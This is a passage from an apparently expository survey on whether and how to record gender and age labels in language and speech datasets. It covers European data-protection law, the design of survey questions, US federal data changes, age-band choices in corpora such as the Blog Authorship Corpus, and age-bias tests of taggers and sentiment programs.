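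The benefit also depends on whether the aim is to predict one person's rating or the average of many. In Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling*, no single trait, such as gender or age, explained more than 6.2% of the variation in how people rated the same text. Most of the rest was individual variation, which shrinks when researchers average over many people:

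expected squared error = *M* + σ²/*n*

Here *M* is the error that a better model could avoid, σ² is the variance of individual differences that the labels cannot explain, and *n* is the number of annotators in the average. In an invented example, σ² is 0.20 and labels reduce *M* from 0.03 to 0.02. For one annotator, the total falls from 0.23 to 0.22, or 4%. For the average of 40 annotators, σ²/*n* is 0.005, so the total falls from 0.035 to 0.025, or 29%.

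The experiments followed this pattern. When trained models received annotators' profiles and reasoned about them, their squared error in predicting the average judgment of all annotators fell from 0.120 to 0.075, but their predictions for individuals became slightly worse. Age labels may therefore be worth collecting to estimate how older people as a group see a text, though they reveal little about any one older person's view. Even the group estimates can go wrong, as *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) found when adding profiles to prompts moved language models' ratings further from those of minority groups.

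### Necessity in European law

In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) limits personal data to what is necessary for the purpose of processing them, a principle called data minimisation. The principle applies to gender and age labels whenever someone can link them to an identifiable person. Deleting names may not prevent this if the remaining labels form a unique combination.

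The Court of Justice of the European Union applied this principle to gender in January 2025, in the *Mousse* case (C-394/23). The French railway company SNCF required people buying tickets online to choose "Monsieur" or "Madame". Mousse, an association that campaigns for LGBT+ rights, complained to the French data protection authority, which rejected the complaint in 2021. According to Euronews (2025), SNCF said it used the information to personalise its messages and to offer women-only carriages on night trains.

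The Court of Justice of the European Union found that collecting customers' titles is not "objectively indispensable" for selling train tickets, particularly when the purpose is to personalise commercial messages (*GDPR and rail transport*, 2025). This is a stricter test than usefulness. A company may like to write "Dear Madam", but it can greet customers politely without a title. Women-only carriages are a better reason to ask about gender, but only when a passenger wants to book one.

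A study comparing women and men needs gender labels to serve its purpose, whereas a ticket sale does not. But data minimisation applies to scientific research too, so the possibility that a label will be useful later is a poor reason to record it.

The GDPR gives extra protection to special categories of data, which include ethnic origin, religious beliefs, political opinions, health and sexual orientation. Gender and age are not among them, so an entry such as "female" or "25–34" is ordinary personal data. A label revealing that someone is transgender is less clear-cut, since it may also reveal something about the person's health. In 2022, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that data can belong to a special category even if they reveal a sensitive trait only indirectly, as a spouse's name can reveal sexual orientation. It is therefore safer to give such labels the extra protection.

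The distinction matters for bias checks because the EU's AI Act has a separate rule allowing special categories of data to be used for them. The rule originally applied only to providers of high-risk systems, such as programs that rank job applicants. IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI* notes that an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026. The rule is now in a new Article 4a.

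Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* sets out the conditions for high-risk systems. Providers may use the data only if this is "strictly necessary" to detect and correct bias, and if other data, such as synthetic or anonymised data, would be inadequate. They must also restrict reuse, keep the data secure and delete them once they have corrected the bias. The new article extends the permission to providers of other AI systems and models, and to deployers (the organisations that use them). Negotiators restored the "strict necessity" standard before the law passed, according to Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI*.

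A developer can usually compare results for women and men, or for younger and older people, under the ordinary GDPR rules. Article 4a becomes relevant if the developer adds a label such as ethnicity or sexual orientation. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the obligations for many high-risk systems will apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026.

### Three worked decisions

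A company building a spelling corrector may have access to its users' gender and birth year, but it should use neither, because the program should change *recieve* to *receive* whoever typed it. If the company hopes the labels would improve accuracy, it should first try training on more text. To check whether the program marks the pronouns *ze* and *hir*, or teenagers' slang, as mistakes, the company can run a list of such words through it without finding out who uses them.

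For an **audit of speech recognition**, the team needs labels because the audit compares error rates between groups. It should record age as well as gender, since performance can vary with both, and it needs more than two gender options if it wants to detect problems for non-binary speakers. It needs this information only from the volunteers who record the test sentences, not from the product's customers. If the team only wants to know whether the system makes more errors on high-pitched voices, it can measure pitch from the recordings and leave gender out. It should not add ethnicity just because the volunteers are already filling in a form, since that would bring in the stricter rules for special categories of data.

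A **study of whether literary prize juries favour men** also needs gender. As in Johnson's study of literary prestige, the relevant label is perceived gender, which the researcher can take from the name, pronouns and biography that came with the book. The researcher does not need authors' private identities and should not look for them. Age is also unnecessary unless the researcher has a specific reason to think it affects the comparison. For example, if the women who enter tend to be younger and juries favour established writers, the age difference could make juries appear to favour men. The researcher should write down that reason before collecting birth years.

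## Choosing gender categories: the arguments for and against a binary

A project with a good reason to record gender has to decide which answers to offer. A choice between "male" and "female" is quick to answer, easy to analyse and consistent with most older data, but it gives a non-binary person no correct answer. The alternatives describe more people accurately but have their own problems. Some of the best arguments for a binary are also arguments for asking about sex separately.

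### Six question designs

The table shows how six common designs might record two invented people. Sam is a transgender man. Alex is a non-binary person who has "male" on their birth certificate.

| Design | Sam | Alex |
|---|---|---|
| Gender: male or female | Male, or female if he thinks the question means sex at birth | Either answer is wrong as a gender |
| Male, female or other | As above | Other |
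| Pick one: man, woman, transgender, non-binary | Man or transgender | Non-binary or transgender |
| Select all that apply from the same list | Man, with or without transgender | Non-binary, with or without transgender |
| Free text | "Man", "M", "trans man" | "Non-binary", "agender", "none" |
| Sex at birth, then current gender | Female, then man | Male, then non-binary |

A question with **two options** puts everyone in exactly one group, which makes the analysis simple. But unless the question specifies sex or gender, the answers mix the two. Larson also points out that on websites with only two options, transgender users may have refused to answer, and if the site required an answer, researchers cannot tell how they chose one.

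Adding "other" at least shows that some people did not fit the first two answers. Larson warns that the word can seem degrading, and that "none of the above" has much the same effect. The resulting group can also be hard to interpret. For example, the "X" that US passport applicants could choose from 2022 meant "unspecified or another gender identity", so it combined people who had a different gender with people who preferred not to give one (Bouton and Redfield, 2026, *Removal of Sexual Orientation and Gender Identity from Federal Data Collections*).

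A third category can fail in text analysis too. In *Theories of “Gender” in NLP Bias Research*, Devinney, Björklund and Björklund (2022) describe their earlier project on news articles, which had a category for gendered language that was not about men or women. The category turned out to contain mostly mentions of mixed groups, because the articles hardly mentioned non-binary people. The team noticed this early and collected more text from another source.

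**A fixed list** that allows only one answer gives more specific groups, but its categories often overlap. Sheppard, Ovalle and colleagues (2026), in *Queer inclusion in speech datasets*, note that one person may be both transgender and non-binary, and that participants in a collection of transmasculine voices described themselves with combinations of these terms. Having to choose only one may discourage people from taking part.

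Listing "transgender" beside "male" and "female" also implies that transgender men are not men. Sanchez, Ross and Markl (2024), in *Beyond the Binary*, found a speech study that described its participants as 34 male, 35 female and 17 transgender speakers, which makes it impossible to tell how many were women.

A longer list doesn't solve the overlap. It may also reveal to participants that gender is a subject of the study, which, as Larson notes, could change how they behave.

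**Selecting all that apply** means people don't have to choose just one category. Starting in 2023, the US National Health Interview Survey let people describe themselves with any combination of male, female, transgender, nonbinary and another gender. Five boxes allow 2⁵ − 1 = 31 combinations, and the percentages for the boxes can add up to more than 100. Researchers also have to decide how to count someone who ticks both "female" and "nonbinary". Counting that person in both groups preserves the answer, but standard tests for comparing two groups assume that nobody belongs to both.

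**Free text** lets people use their own words, but researchers then have to sort the answers and deal with spelling mistakes, jokes and replies they do not understand.

**Separate questions on sex and gender identity** avoid mixing the two properties. The National Academies panel recommended asking about gender by default. For surveys that need both, it recommended the two-step method in 2022: one question on sex assigned at birth and one on current gender. Comparing the two answers identifies transgender people even if they call themselves simply "man" or "woman". The method still misrecords people if the answer options for either question don't fit them. For instance, an intersex person may find that neither "male" nor "female" describes their body.

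The two-step method is sensitive to careless answers because transgender people are a small minority. Suppose that 100 people in a survey of 10,000 are transgender and answer correctly, and that 0.5% of the other 9,900 tick the wrong box on one question. About 50 cisgender people will then appear to be transgender, making up a third of the 150 people counted as transgender. Asking people whose answers differ to confirm them would catch most of these mistakes.

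The sex question also needs precise wording, because the sex on a person's passport may differ from the sex recorded at birth. Sanchez and colleagues describe how Prolific, a website where researchers recruit paid participants, asks for the sex on a person's official documents and lets the person add gender identity and trans history. Countries such as Australia, Germany and India also allow a third marker on these documents.

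### Merging free-text answers

Larson's grouping of eight free-text labels, mentioned earlier, shows how a binary can return after the questionnaire is over:

| Participants' labels | Larson's category |
|---|---|
| F, Fem, Female, female | Gender F |
| Cis Male, M, Male, Masculine | Gender M |

Some of these mergers are harmless, such as "Female" with "female", which differ only in a capital letter. But merging "Cis Male" with "Male" discards the fact that someone chose to mention being cisgender, and "Masculine" could describe how a person behaves or dresses. Treating the labels in each row as equivalent requires assumptions about what the participants meant.

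Larson's category names make the grouping visible, but the result is still binary, partly because none of the participants' eight labels clearly named a gender other than man or woman. If one person had typed "non-binary", Larson would have had to add a group, leave that person out of the comparison or assign them to a group that contradicted their answer.

The rules for grouping answers matter more when the answers vary more. Suppose, in an invented dataset, that 12 people write "non-binary", five write "non-binary woman" and three write "agender" (having no gender). A researcher who accepts only the exact term "non-binary" will report 12 non-binary people. One who uses it as an umbrella term for all three answers will report 20. One who includes the agender people but counts the five non-binary women only as women will report 15. Researchers should set these rules before looking at the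 results, so that nobody can choose the grouping that gives the most interesting finding.

Published population estimates vary at least as much. The Advocate's *LGBTQ+ people are everywhere. Trump is cutting the data that shows it* (2026) reports three figures for US adults: 2.3% "transgender or gender-expansive" from the Human Rights Campaign, 1.1% transgender from Gallup and 0.8% from the Williams Institute, a research centre at UCLA. The Human Rights Campaign's category is broader, but the estimates also come from different surveys and years, so category differences cannot explain the whole gap.

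### The case for more than two categories

A label is valid if it measures what it is named for. A "gender" field with only two values isn't valid for non-binary people, however carefully it is filled in, because neither value describes their gender. This objection doesn't apply in the same way to a field that explicitly records sex at birth, because non-binary people can usually answer that question correctly.

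Respect for participants is a separate argument against a binary. Larson bases it on the Belmont Report, a 1979 statement of principles for US research on people, which requires researchers to give weight to participants' considered choices. A compulsory binary gender question makes non-binary participants misgender themselves to take part, which is a burden on them even if it doesn't affect the results.

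The remaining argument is about how systems behave when non-binary people are missing from the data. For *Harms of Gender Exclusivity and Challenges in Non-Binary Representation in Language Technologies* (2021), Dev, Monajatipoor and colleagues surveyed 19 non-binary people who were familiar with AI. They recruited participants through social media and mailing lists, did not pay them and made every question optional. Participants tried public demonstrations of programs that find names in a text, work out which words refer to the same person, or translate. They then answered open questions about whether each task could harm non-binary people. The researchers deliberately gave no examples of such harm.

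For each of the three tasks, more than 84% of participants could think of an undesirable outcome, and misgendering was a common concern. Participants considered the possible harms of translation the most severe. A translation program might turn a genderless pronoun into "she" because the sentence is about a nurse. A program that finds names might fail to recognise an unusual chosen name as a person's, causing software that screens job applications to reject that person's résumé. Outside these tasks, participants worried that an insurer's system might refuse a claim because a diagnosis did not seem to match the patient's recorded gender.

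Participants also said the exclusion might begin when developers leave non-binary identities out of the possible labels, discard non-binary people's data as outliers, or think the group is too small to justify changing a system.

The sample was narrow as well as small. All but two participants were white, none were Black, Indigenous or Latinx, and most came from the United States, Canada or western Europe. Dev and colleagues acknowledge that this limits their conclusions, and describe the survey mainly as a test of its design. The questions were about what could go wrong, so the answers are useful for identifying kinds of harm but cannot show how common they are.

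The researchers then tested one of these concerns on BERT, the language model that Hung and colleagues also used. They gave it pairs of sentences. The first said that a person went to, for example, a hospital for "his", "her" or "their" appointment, and BERT had to fill in the missing pronoun at the start of the second. The people had first names that are unisex or only weakly associated with one gender. BERT ranked "he" first in 86% of cases after "his", and "she" first in 79% after "her", but "they" first in only 52% after "their". It never ranked the newer pronouns *xe* and *ze* first.

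Dev and colleagues attribute the zeros to BERT's fixed vocabulary, which lacks *xe* and *ze*. English Wikipedia, a typical source of training text, contained over 15 million uses of "he" but only about 4,500 of "xe", most of them references to an organisation called Xe. BERT dates from 2018, so its scores are little evidence of how current models perform, but they do show that a system can misgender someone even when the text has just used the right pronoun.

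This experiment supports wider testing more directly than it supports wider labels, because the team did not need to know any writer's gender. Labels become necessary when the problem lies in how people speak or write and no list of words can reveal it. Sheppard and colleagues cite an evaluation of speech models in which every model performed worse for speakers who had chosen "other" as their gender. The result is preliminary, since no language had more than 86 such speakers, but a dataset with only two gender options could not have produced it.

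Even research on gender bias has mostly worked with two genders. Devinney and colleagues examined 176 papers on the subject in two batches. In the first batch, 118 of 126 papers (93.6%) used methods that considered only men and women. In the second, which dated from 2020 and 2021, 41 of 50 (82%) did. About a third of the papers in the second batch mentioned that gender is not binary but did not reflect this in their methods.

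### Comparability with older data

Researchers often keep two gender categories because other data use them. They may want to check whether a sample resembles the population in a census, or to repeat an earlier study. Devinney and colleagues quote a 2021 paper in which Dayanık and Padó assumed two genders "to be compatible with existing datasets" and added that they did not mean to reject non-binary gender. Devinney and colleagues reply that the assumption rejects non-binary gender whatever the motive. Requiring every new dataset to match the old ones would also prevent the categories from ever changing.

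Their reply is persuasive about new datasets but less so about old ones. Somebody who reanalyses a corpus from 2002 cannot ask its authors how they identified, and dropping all such corpora would prevent researchers from studying how language has changed. For such corpora, it is reasonable to use the binary label and describe it as a limitation.

Comparability with binary data is a weak reason to ask only a binary question in a new dataset. A researcher who records sex and gender separately can compare the sex answers with a census that asks about sex. A researcher who has only a multi-option gender question can compare just the women and men, and report how many people this leaves out. But nobody can work out from a column of "male" and "female" which people were non-binary.

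### Voices and the case for recording sex

Sex is more directly relevant to speech than to writing. Sanchez and colleagues explain that people who have gone through a testosterone puberty tend to have longer and thicker vocal cords and so speak at a lower pitch on average. Gender identity by itself has no such effect, so a study of how anatomy shapes the voice needs information about speakers' bodies.

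Sex at birth is still an imperfect substitute for that information. According to Sanchez and colleagues, most cisgender men, some transgender women, many transgender men and many non-binary people have experienced a testosterone puberty. A transgender man who has taken testosterone may have a low voice even though his birth certificate lists him as female. If voice changes matter, asking about them would be more accurate, though also more intrusive.

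Confusing sex with gender can distort results most when one sex is rare in the data. In a hypothetical set of recordings of 1,000 people in a mostly male occupation, 20 were female at birth, with an average pitch of 200 hertz (vibrations per second), and 980 were male, with an average of 120. If ten of the 980 are transgender women whose voices are typical of that group, and everyone else is cisgender, the dataset contains 30 women with an average pitch of (20 × 200 + 10 × 120) / 30, or about 173 hertz. That average is correct for the women in the dataset, but it is a poor estimate of how female anatomy affects pitch. With 500 people of each sex, including five transgender women, the average for women would be about 199 hertz.

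This kind of problem prompted the British review mentioned earlier, which the sociologist Alice Sullivan led and the government published in March 2025. Sullivan was concerned that public bodies had lost data on sex by replacing questions about it with questions about gender, or by mixing the two. Asking about sex and gender separately, as the review recommended, would prevent this and also make it easier to measure discrimination against transgender people.

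British law has since drawn a similar distinction. The House of Commons Library's *Supreme Court judgment on the meaning of "sex" in the Equality Act* explains that in April 2025 the UK Supreme Court interpreted "sex" in the Equality Act 2010 as biological sex. The ruling defines the word only for that Act, so it does not determine which property a language researcher should study.

The review's reasoning applies well to speech and to official statistics, where sex affects health and the body. It is a weaker reason to ask about sex when collecting most datasets of written text. Upbringing, social circle and readers' expectations plausibly influence whether somebody writes *the* or *she*, but anatomy has no obvious direct influence. Recording sex at birth in these datasets would add a sensitive fact about each writer without measuring the likely causes of differences in word choice.

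### Exposure and essentialism

More detailed labels can endanger the people they are meant to include. The two-step method reveals the most, because anyone who sees both answers can identify a transgender person who has told nobody else. Free-text answers can also identify someone if nobody else in the dataset uses the same term. The risk is greater with speech because recordings are harder to anonymise than text, as Sheppard and colleagues note. They also warn that developers could use labelled voices to build systems that claim to detect who is queer.

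Sanchez and colleagues similarly warn that a program that learns to detect sex assigned at birth from a voice is, in the worst case, essentially a machine for "outing" transgender people. These risks are a good reason to make the questions optional and to share the answers only with people who need them. They can also justify asking a less detailed question, or none, but they don't make it more accurate to record a non-binary person as a man or a woman.

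Another objection is that adding a third category does not prevent essentialism. Researchers can still treat the average writing styles of women, men and non-binary people as the nature of each group. Dev and colleagues call a single third category counterproductive and report that people perceive it as harmful. "Non-binary" covers people who move between genders, people who have none and many others. They have no more reason to share a writing style than the women whom Bamman and colleagues found in 20 different clusters. Dev and colleagues also question whether language models should represent gender as a set of separate categories at all, since a person's gender and the words for it can change.

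This is a sound objection to drawing conclusions about a "non-binary style", but it is a weaker objection to an audit. A team that wants to know whether its speech recogniser fails non-binary speakers needs to find them, but does not have to assume they sound alike. Going back to two categories would not reduce essentialism, because those are the categories people most readily treat as natural kinds. Researchers can collect more detailed answers and still examine how much people vary within each group.

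### Federal data in the United States

US policy moved towards separate gender identity questions and then abruptly away from them. In 2022, President Biden's Executive Order 14075 called for federal data that could measure disparities affecting LGBTQI+ people while protecting their privacy. The Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal data collection, then recommended how to ask the questions, according to SHADAC, a health data centre at the University of Minnesota.

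President Trump revoked that order on 20 January 2025. His *Executive Order 14168* (2025) made it federal policy to recognise two unchangeable sexes. It defines a female as a person who belongs, at conception, to the sex that produces the large reproductive cell, and a male as a person who belongs, at conception, to the sex that produces the small one. Federal forms that require a person's sex must list male or female and must not request gender identity.

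The order presents this as a defence of women's legal protections and of scientific inquiry, and argues that gender identity is too subjective to replace sex. That argument applies only to substituting one for the other, which the National Academies panel and the Sullivan review had already avoided by separating the two questions. The order allows only the question about sex. A form also cannot verify that people's answers match its definition of sex. A transgender woman may tick "female" unless the question specifies sex at birth.

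By February 2025, the Census Bureau had taken steps to remove gender identity questions from at least four surveys, including the National Crime Victimization Survey, according to NPR's *Census Bureau stopped work on data for protecting trans rights* (2025). The government also backed away from plans to add such questions to other Census Bureau surveys, according to KFF's *Trump Administration Actions to Curb Data Collection*.

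Bouton and Redfield counted about 360 federal data collections that had removed a question on sexual orientation or gender identity by late January 2026. Of these, 338 had lost a gender identity question:

| Type of collection | One question | Two-step | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| National surveys | 14 | 19 | 33 |
| Population surveillance | 14 | 12 | 26 |
| Evaluation research | 19 | 92 | 111 |
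| Programme monitoring | 87 | 12 | 99 |
| Administrative forms | 60 | 9 | 69 |
| All | 194 | 144 | 338 |

Research projects had mostly used the two-step method, and routine forms a single question. Mother Jones' *Trump's Minions Have Quietly Disappeared Most Federal Data on Gender Identity* (2026) reported that most of the changes to federal data collection left people to choose between male and female. Agencies made 300 of the changes through a procedure for "non-substantive" revisions and 34 through formal public notice and comment.

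Officials first told interviewers to skip a question asking crime victims whether an offender had targeted them because of their gender identity, but restored it in May 2025 because a hate crime law uses that term. Three federally funded but privately run studies, including the General Social Survey, also removed gender identity questions or results.

The Education Department was still removing data under the policy in September 2026, when it released its civil rights survey of public schools for 2023–2024. The survey had offered "nonbinary" as a category beside male and female, and about 1,800 of more than 13,000 school districts had reported such data in the last collection. *Trump administration scrubs gender-based bullying data from school civil rights survey* (Lurye, 2026) reports that the department had replaced all the figures related to gender identity with a code for data suppressed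 under the order.

At the end of October, The Advocate reported that the government was still removing questions. Andrew Flores, a researcher at the Williams Institute, had used federal data to show that transgender people are victims of crime more often than cisgender people. He estimated that researchers would lose nearly a decade of information because, even if a future administration restored the questions, collecting enough comparable data would take years. The change made the survey categories match older binary data, but researchers can no longer compare new results with the more detailed data from the years just before it.

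## Choosing age categories

Many datasets store age bands instead of years, so their compilers have to decide where each band begins and ends. They have often chosen these boundaries only because they suited the available data.

*Computational Sociolinguistics* (2015), a survey of research on language and social identity, reports that one team divided people at age 18, another at 30, another at 40, and another at both 20 and 40. The survey notes that researchers chose bands to suit the ages in their own data, which makes results hard to compare. Hovy and Søgaard (2015) write in *Tagging Performance Correlates with Author Age* that sociolinguists agree language differs between age groups, but that it is not clear where to divide them. They compared writers under 35 with writers over 45 only because this gave them groups of equal size with ten years between them.

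One practical reason to use age bands is sample size. A dataset of 300 writers aged 15 to 74 averages only five writers per year of age, too few to say anything about 37-year-olds in particular.

Scores are hard to compare between systems that use different age bands. *Probabilistic Inference of Twitter Users' Age based on What They Follow* (2016) compared a new system, which sorted people into under 18, 18–44 and 45 or over, with an older one for Dutch tweets, which divided them at ages 20 and 40. Both had an F1 score of 86 out of 100, and the paper concludes that they performed equally well. But a 42-year-old belongs in the middle band of the new system and the top band of the older one, and the two systems also classified different users, so the equal scores do not show that they were equally good at judging age.

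### What a cut at 30 does

Suppose a dataset divides writers into "under 30" and "30 and over". Writers aged 30 and 60 then share a class, but a writer aged 29 falls into the other one. If a program guesses that the 29-year-old is 30, this counts as an error, and one as large as guessing that a 14-year-old is 70. Guessing that the 60-year-old is 30 counts as correct. *What's my age?* (2018) similarly criticizes a 17–30 band because it groups people aged 18 and 28 together, so a system recommending products would treat them alike.

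Age bands can also distort averages. In an invented example, 30-year-olds use 60 emoticons per 10,000 words, and the rate falls by 10 with each decade after that. Writers in the "30 and over" band would then use about 55 in a dataset where their average age is 35, but about 30 in a dataset where it is 60. Someone comparing the two datasets might conclude that they come from different cultures, when the difference is due to the writers' ages.

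A top band with no upper limit, such as "45 and over", can hide the absence of old people. Park, Bernstein and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Representation and Representativeness of Age in AI Data Sets*, looked at 92 datasets of faces and found only five that contained anyone older than 65. A reader of a text dataset labelled "45+" could not tell from the label whether it had the same gap.

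### The Blog Authorship Corpus

The age bands that PAN used in 2013 came from *The Blog Authorship Corpus*, a collection of posts by 19,320 bloggers that Schler, Koppel and two colleagues gathered from blogger.com in August 2004. The bloggers stated their own ages. The corpus has 8,240 bloggers aged 13–17, 8,086 aged 23–27 and 2,994 aged 33–47, with equal numbers of male and female bloggers in each band. It has nobody aged 18–22 or 28–32, and nobody over 47. The last band spans 15 years, while the other two span five years each.

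Rosenthal and McKeown (2011) explain in *Age Prediction in Blogs* that many of the blogs had been active for several years, so a blogger could have written some posts in one age band and the rest in the next. The gaps between bands were a sensible way to make this less common, but they also removed the people who would be hardest for a program to classify.

An invented example shows how much this can matter. A program estimates bloggers' ages with normally distributed errors that have a standard deviation of five years, then sorts the bloggers into "under 20" and "20 and over". There are equal numbers of bloggers of every age. The program misclassifies a 17-year-old if its estimate is at least three years too high, which has a probability of Φ(−3/5), or about 27%. For a 13-year-old, the estimate has to be at least seven years too high, which has a probability of Φ(−7/5), or about 8%. Averaged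 over the ages 13–17 and 23–27, the program is right 83% of the time.

If the 18- to 22-year-olds are added back to the dataset, the same program classifies only 59% of them correctly, because they are all within two years of the age cutoff. Its accuracy over all ages from 13 to 27 falls to 75%.

Results from real data fit this pattern. On the original corpus, Schler and colleagues' program put 76.2% of bloggers in the correct band, compared with 43% for always guessing the largest band. It could tell the youngest band from the oldest with over 96% accuracy but mistook many bloggers in their thirties and forties for people in their twenties. In a 2009 study of chat messages, summarised by Rosenthal and McKeown, Tam and Martell separated teenagers from people in their thirties, forties or fifties with more than 90% accuracy, but reached at most 76% when separating teenagers from people in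 their twenties.

Rosenthal and McKeown repeated the experiment with 11,521 blogs from another site, LiveJournal, using the bands 18–22, 28–32 and 38–42. Their program distinguished the youngest from the oldest with 94.5% accuracy, the youngest from the middle band with 80.5%, and the middle band from the oldest with 72.1%. The last two comparisons are both between bands ten years apart, so the lower accuracy for the older pair suggests that people's writing changes less after 30 than before.

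An earlier team had tried to divide LiveJournal bloggers at 18 with no gap, and its program did no better than always choosing the larger group. But good results don't require a gap. Rosenthal and McKeown also tried every birth year from 1975 to 1988 as a dividing line, without leaving out anyone near it. Their best programs correctly classified 80% of unseen blogs when the line was at 1979 and 82% when it was at 1984. They had drawn bloggers evenly from a wide range of birth years, so many were much older or younger than the dividing line.

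A more basic problem arises when developers use a program trained on the original corpus on members of the public. The program has to put a 20-year-old in the "10s", "20s" or "30s", but the corpus defines these bands so that none includes age 20. Anyone reporting the program's accuracy should therefore say that the figure applies only to people whose ages fall within the three bands.

### Age or generation

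Rosenthal and McKeown looked at those birth years because people born then were of college age when instant messaging, texting and social networks were spreading, which the researchers expected to have affected how they wrote. This is a better reason for a boundary than equal group sizes, but the boundary separates generations rather than ages. Somebody born in 1984 stays in the same generation, but was 26 in 2010 and is 42 in 2026.

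Most datasets cannot show whether a difference between age groups comes from age grading, in which people change their language as they grow older, or from generational change, in which a generation keeps its habits as it ages. *Computational Sociolinguistics* gives the example of younger Twitter users, who put more smileys in their tweets. They may use fewer as they grow older, or they may go on using them. Texts from a single year fit both explanations equally well.

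If smiley use is a habit of a generation rather than of an age group, a program trained in 2010 to associate smileys with people in their twenties will underestimate the ages of those same people in 2026. A dataset should therefore record either the writer's age and the date of each text, or the writer's birth year, which does not change.

### Bands, exact years and life stages

The Dutch system with cuts at 20 and 40 comes from *How Old Do You Think I Am?* (Nguyen, Gravel and colleagues, 2013), which compares age bands, life stages and exact ages as labels. Annotators used tweets, Twitter profiles and pages on sites such as Facebook and LinkedIn to give more than 3,000 Dutch Twitter users an age in years and a life stage, such as pupil, student or worker. The researchers then trained programs to predict each kind of label.

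The University of Twente's *Computer guesses age and gender of tweeters* reports that programs guessed Twitter users' ages better than people did, but both had difficulty with older users. Most changes in language happened at young ages. The programs' average error in predicting exact age was under four years.

The table shows how the three kinds of label would sort five invented people.

| Person | Exact age | Band | Life stage |
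|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, studying physics | 24 | 20–39 | Student |
| Ben, an engineer | 38 | 20–39 | Worker |
| Carla, an engineer | 41 | 40+ | Worker |
| David, retraining as a nurse | 45 | 40+ | Student |
| Eva, a retired teacher | 67 | 40+ | Retiree |

**Bands** separate Ben from Carla, who are three years apart and do the same job, and put Carla with Eva, who is 26 years older. They hide all age differences within a band, but they give researchers enough people in each group to compare and reveal less about each person. They can also make a program look better than it is. *How well can machine learning predict demographics of social media users?* (2017), a review of earlier studies, found that performance generally fell as the number of categories rose. A program that guesses at random is right half the time with two equally large bands and a fifth of the time with five.

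**Exact ages in years** preserve the order of ages and the distance between them. Researchers can group them into bands later, but can't recover exact ages from bands. Exact ages still don't show social position, since a 24-year-old and a 45-year-old may both be full-time students. An exact birth year also makes a person easier to identify.

The usual way to predict exact ages is linear regression, which Nguyen and colleagues used in their guessing-game study. It adds up weighted word frequencies, as Koppel and colleagues' gender classifier did, but treats the total as an age in years. Its limitation is that each word has the same weight at every age, while a habit that fades quickly between 15 and 20 may hardly change between 40 and 60. A small difference in a word's frequency can therefore correspond to a few months of a teenager's life or many years of an adult's. Average error also counts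 a four-year mistake the same at any age, although taking a 14-year-old for 18 matters more for most purposes than taking a 60-year-old for 64.

**Life stages** put Ana with David and Ben with Carla. This may be the best grouping for research on how work or study affects language. Some programs trained on age bands probably detect life stage anyway. In *Predicting age groups of Twitter users based on language and metadata features*, the most useful words included "school" for youths and "college" for young adults.

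Life-stage categories don't record when someone grew up. David grew up two decades before Ana and may write quite differently from her. The stages also overlap, since many students have jobs, and they don't mean the same thing in every country. People often reach them at different ages depending on their gender. Eckert observed, for instance, that the age considered right for marrying often differs for women and men. Researchers who study age therefore need to take gender into account. *Computational Sociolinguistics* reports that features more common in men's writing also become more common with age, so a program may overestimate men's ages.

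For most new datasets, the best choice is to ask for the year of birth, keep it private, and publish only the age bands that the research needs. The compilers can then check whether a result changes when they use different age boundaries. Life stage is worth adding if the research question is about social position. If researchers only need to know whether people are adults, they should ask only that.

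### Early tests of unequal treatment

Hovy and Søgaard wanted age labels to check whether part-of-speech taggers, programs that label each word as a noun, a verb and so on, worked equally well for younger and older writers. Developers commonly trained these taggers on articles from the *Wall Street Journal* of 1989 and the *Frankfurter Rundschau* of the early 1990s. Both newspapers had mostly middle-aged readers, so the researchers suspected that the taggers would handle older people's language better.

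"Tagging Performance Correlates with Author Age" used Trustpilot reviews, as Hovy's classification study did, with 600 sentences in each of English and German labelled by hand. The reviews were balanced by gender and region so that neither would explain a difference between age groups. Averaged over two part-of-speech taggers, accuracy in German was 86.68% for writers under 35 and 88.22% for writers over 45. In English it was 88.08% and 88.33%. The taggers made about 13% more errors on younger Germans' reviews than on older Germans', but only about 2% more on younger English writers' reviews. The age difference was statistically significant in three of the four combinations of tagger and language.

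The main reason was grammar rather than new slang. Younger reviewers used no more words missing from the newspapers than older reviewers did. In English, younger people used more constructions built around verbs, while older people, like the newspapers, used more built around nouns. In German, the taggers had trouble with informal sentences that drop the pronoun and start with the verb, such as *Kann mich nicht beschweren* ("Can't complain").

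The study left out everyone between 35 and 45, so it cannot show at what age the taggers began to do better. If it had included those people and split everyone into a younger and an older half, the gap might have been smaller.

A program can also treat people unequally because of the ages a text mentions, regardless of who wrote it. In *Addressing Age-Related Bias in Sentiment Analysis*, Díaz, Johnson and colleagues (2018) took 121 sentences from a blogging community of older adults, such as "Old age is worth waiting for", and replaced "old" with "young". They ran both versions through 15 popular programs that rate text as positive, neutral or negative. They report that the "young" versions were 66% more likely to score as positive.

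Changing "old" to "young" multiplied the odds of a positive rather than a neutral rating by 1.66. By Díaz and colleagues' statistical model, programs that rely on word lists and that their developers had not tested on social media would rate about 31% of the "old" sentences and 44% of the "young" ones as positive. For programs that had learned from labelled examples, the model multiplies the 1.66 by a further 0.59, which gives about 0.98, so the bias towards "young" practically disappears, at least for programs tested on other kinds of text. "Old" did not make a negative rating significantly more likely.

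Díaz and colleagues also trained their own program on tweets chosen to reduce age bias, and cut the bias to about a tenth. Like Dev and colleagues' test of BERT, their main experiment needed no labels for the writers.

The two studies tested taggers trained on newspapers from around 1990 and sentiment programs from before 2018, so their figures don't measure how large language models treat younger and older people. A team could still run either test on a current model.

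### Predicting who is under 18

The most widely used age division today has only two categories, under 18 and adult. ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, has more than a billion weekly users, and in January 2026 it began predicting which accounts belong to people under 18, as OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) describes. The prediction draws on the user's stated age, how long the account has existed, the times of day when the person is active and how their use changes over time. OpenAI's help page *Age prediction in ChatGPT* also lists the general topics of conversation. If the prediction is uncertain, the system treats the user as a minor.

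Since August 2026, users have received ChatGPT for Teens by default if they give an age of 13 to 17 or if the system predicts that they are under 18 (Constantin, *ChatGPT for Teens*, 2026). This version limits violent and sexual content, reminds users to take breaks, and has instructions not to call itself a friend or suggest that it has feelings.

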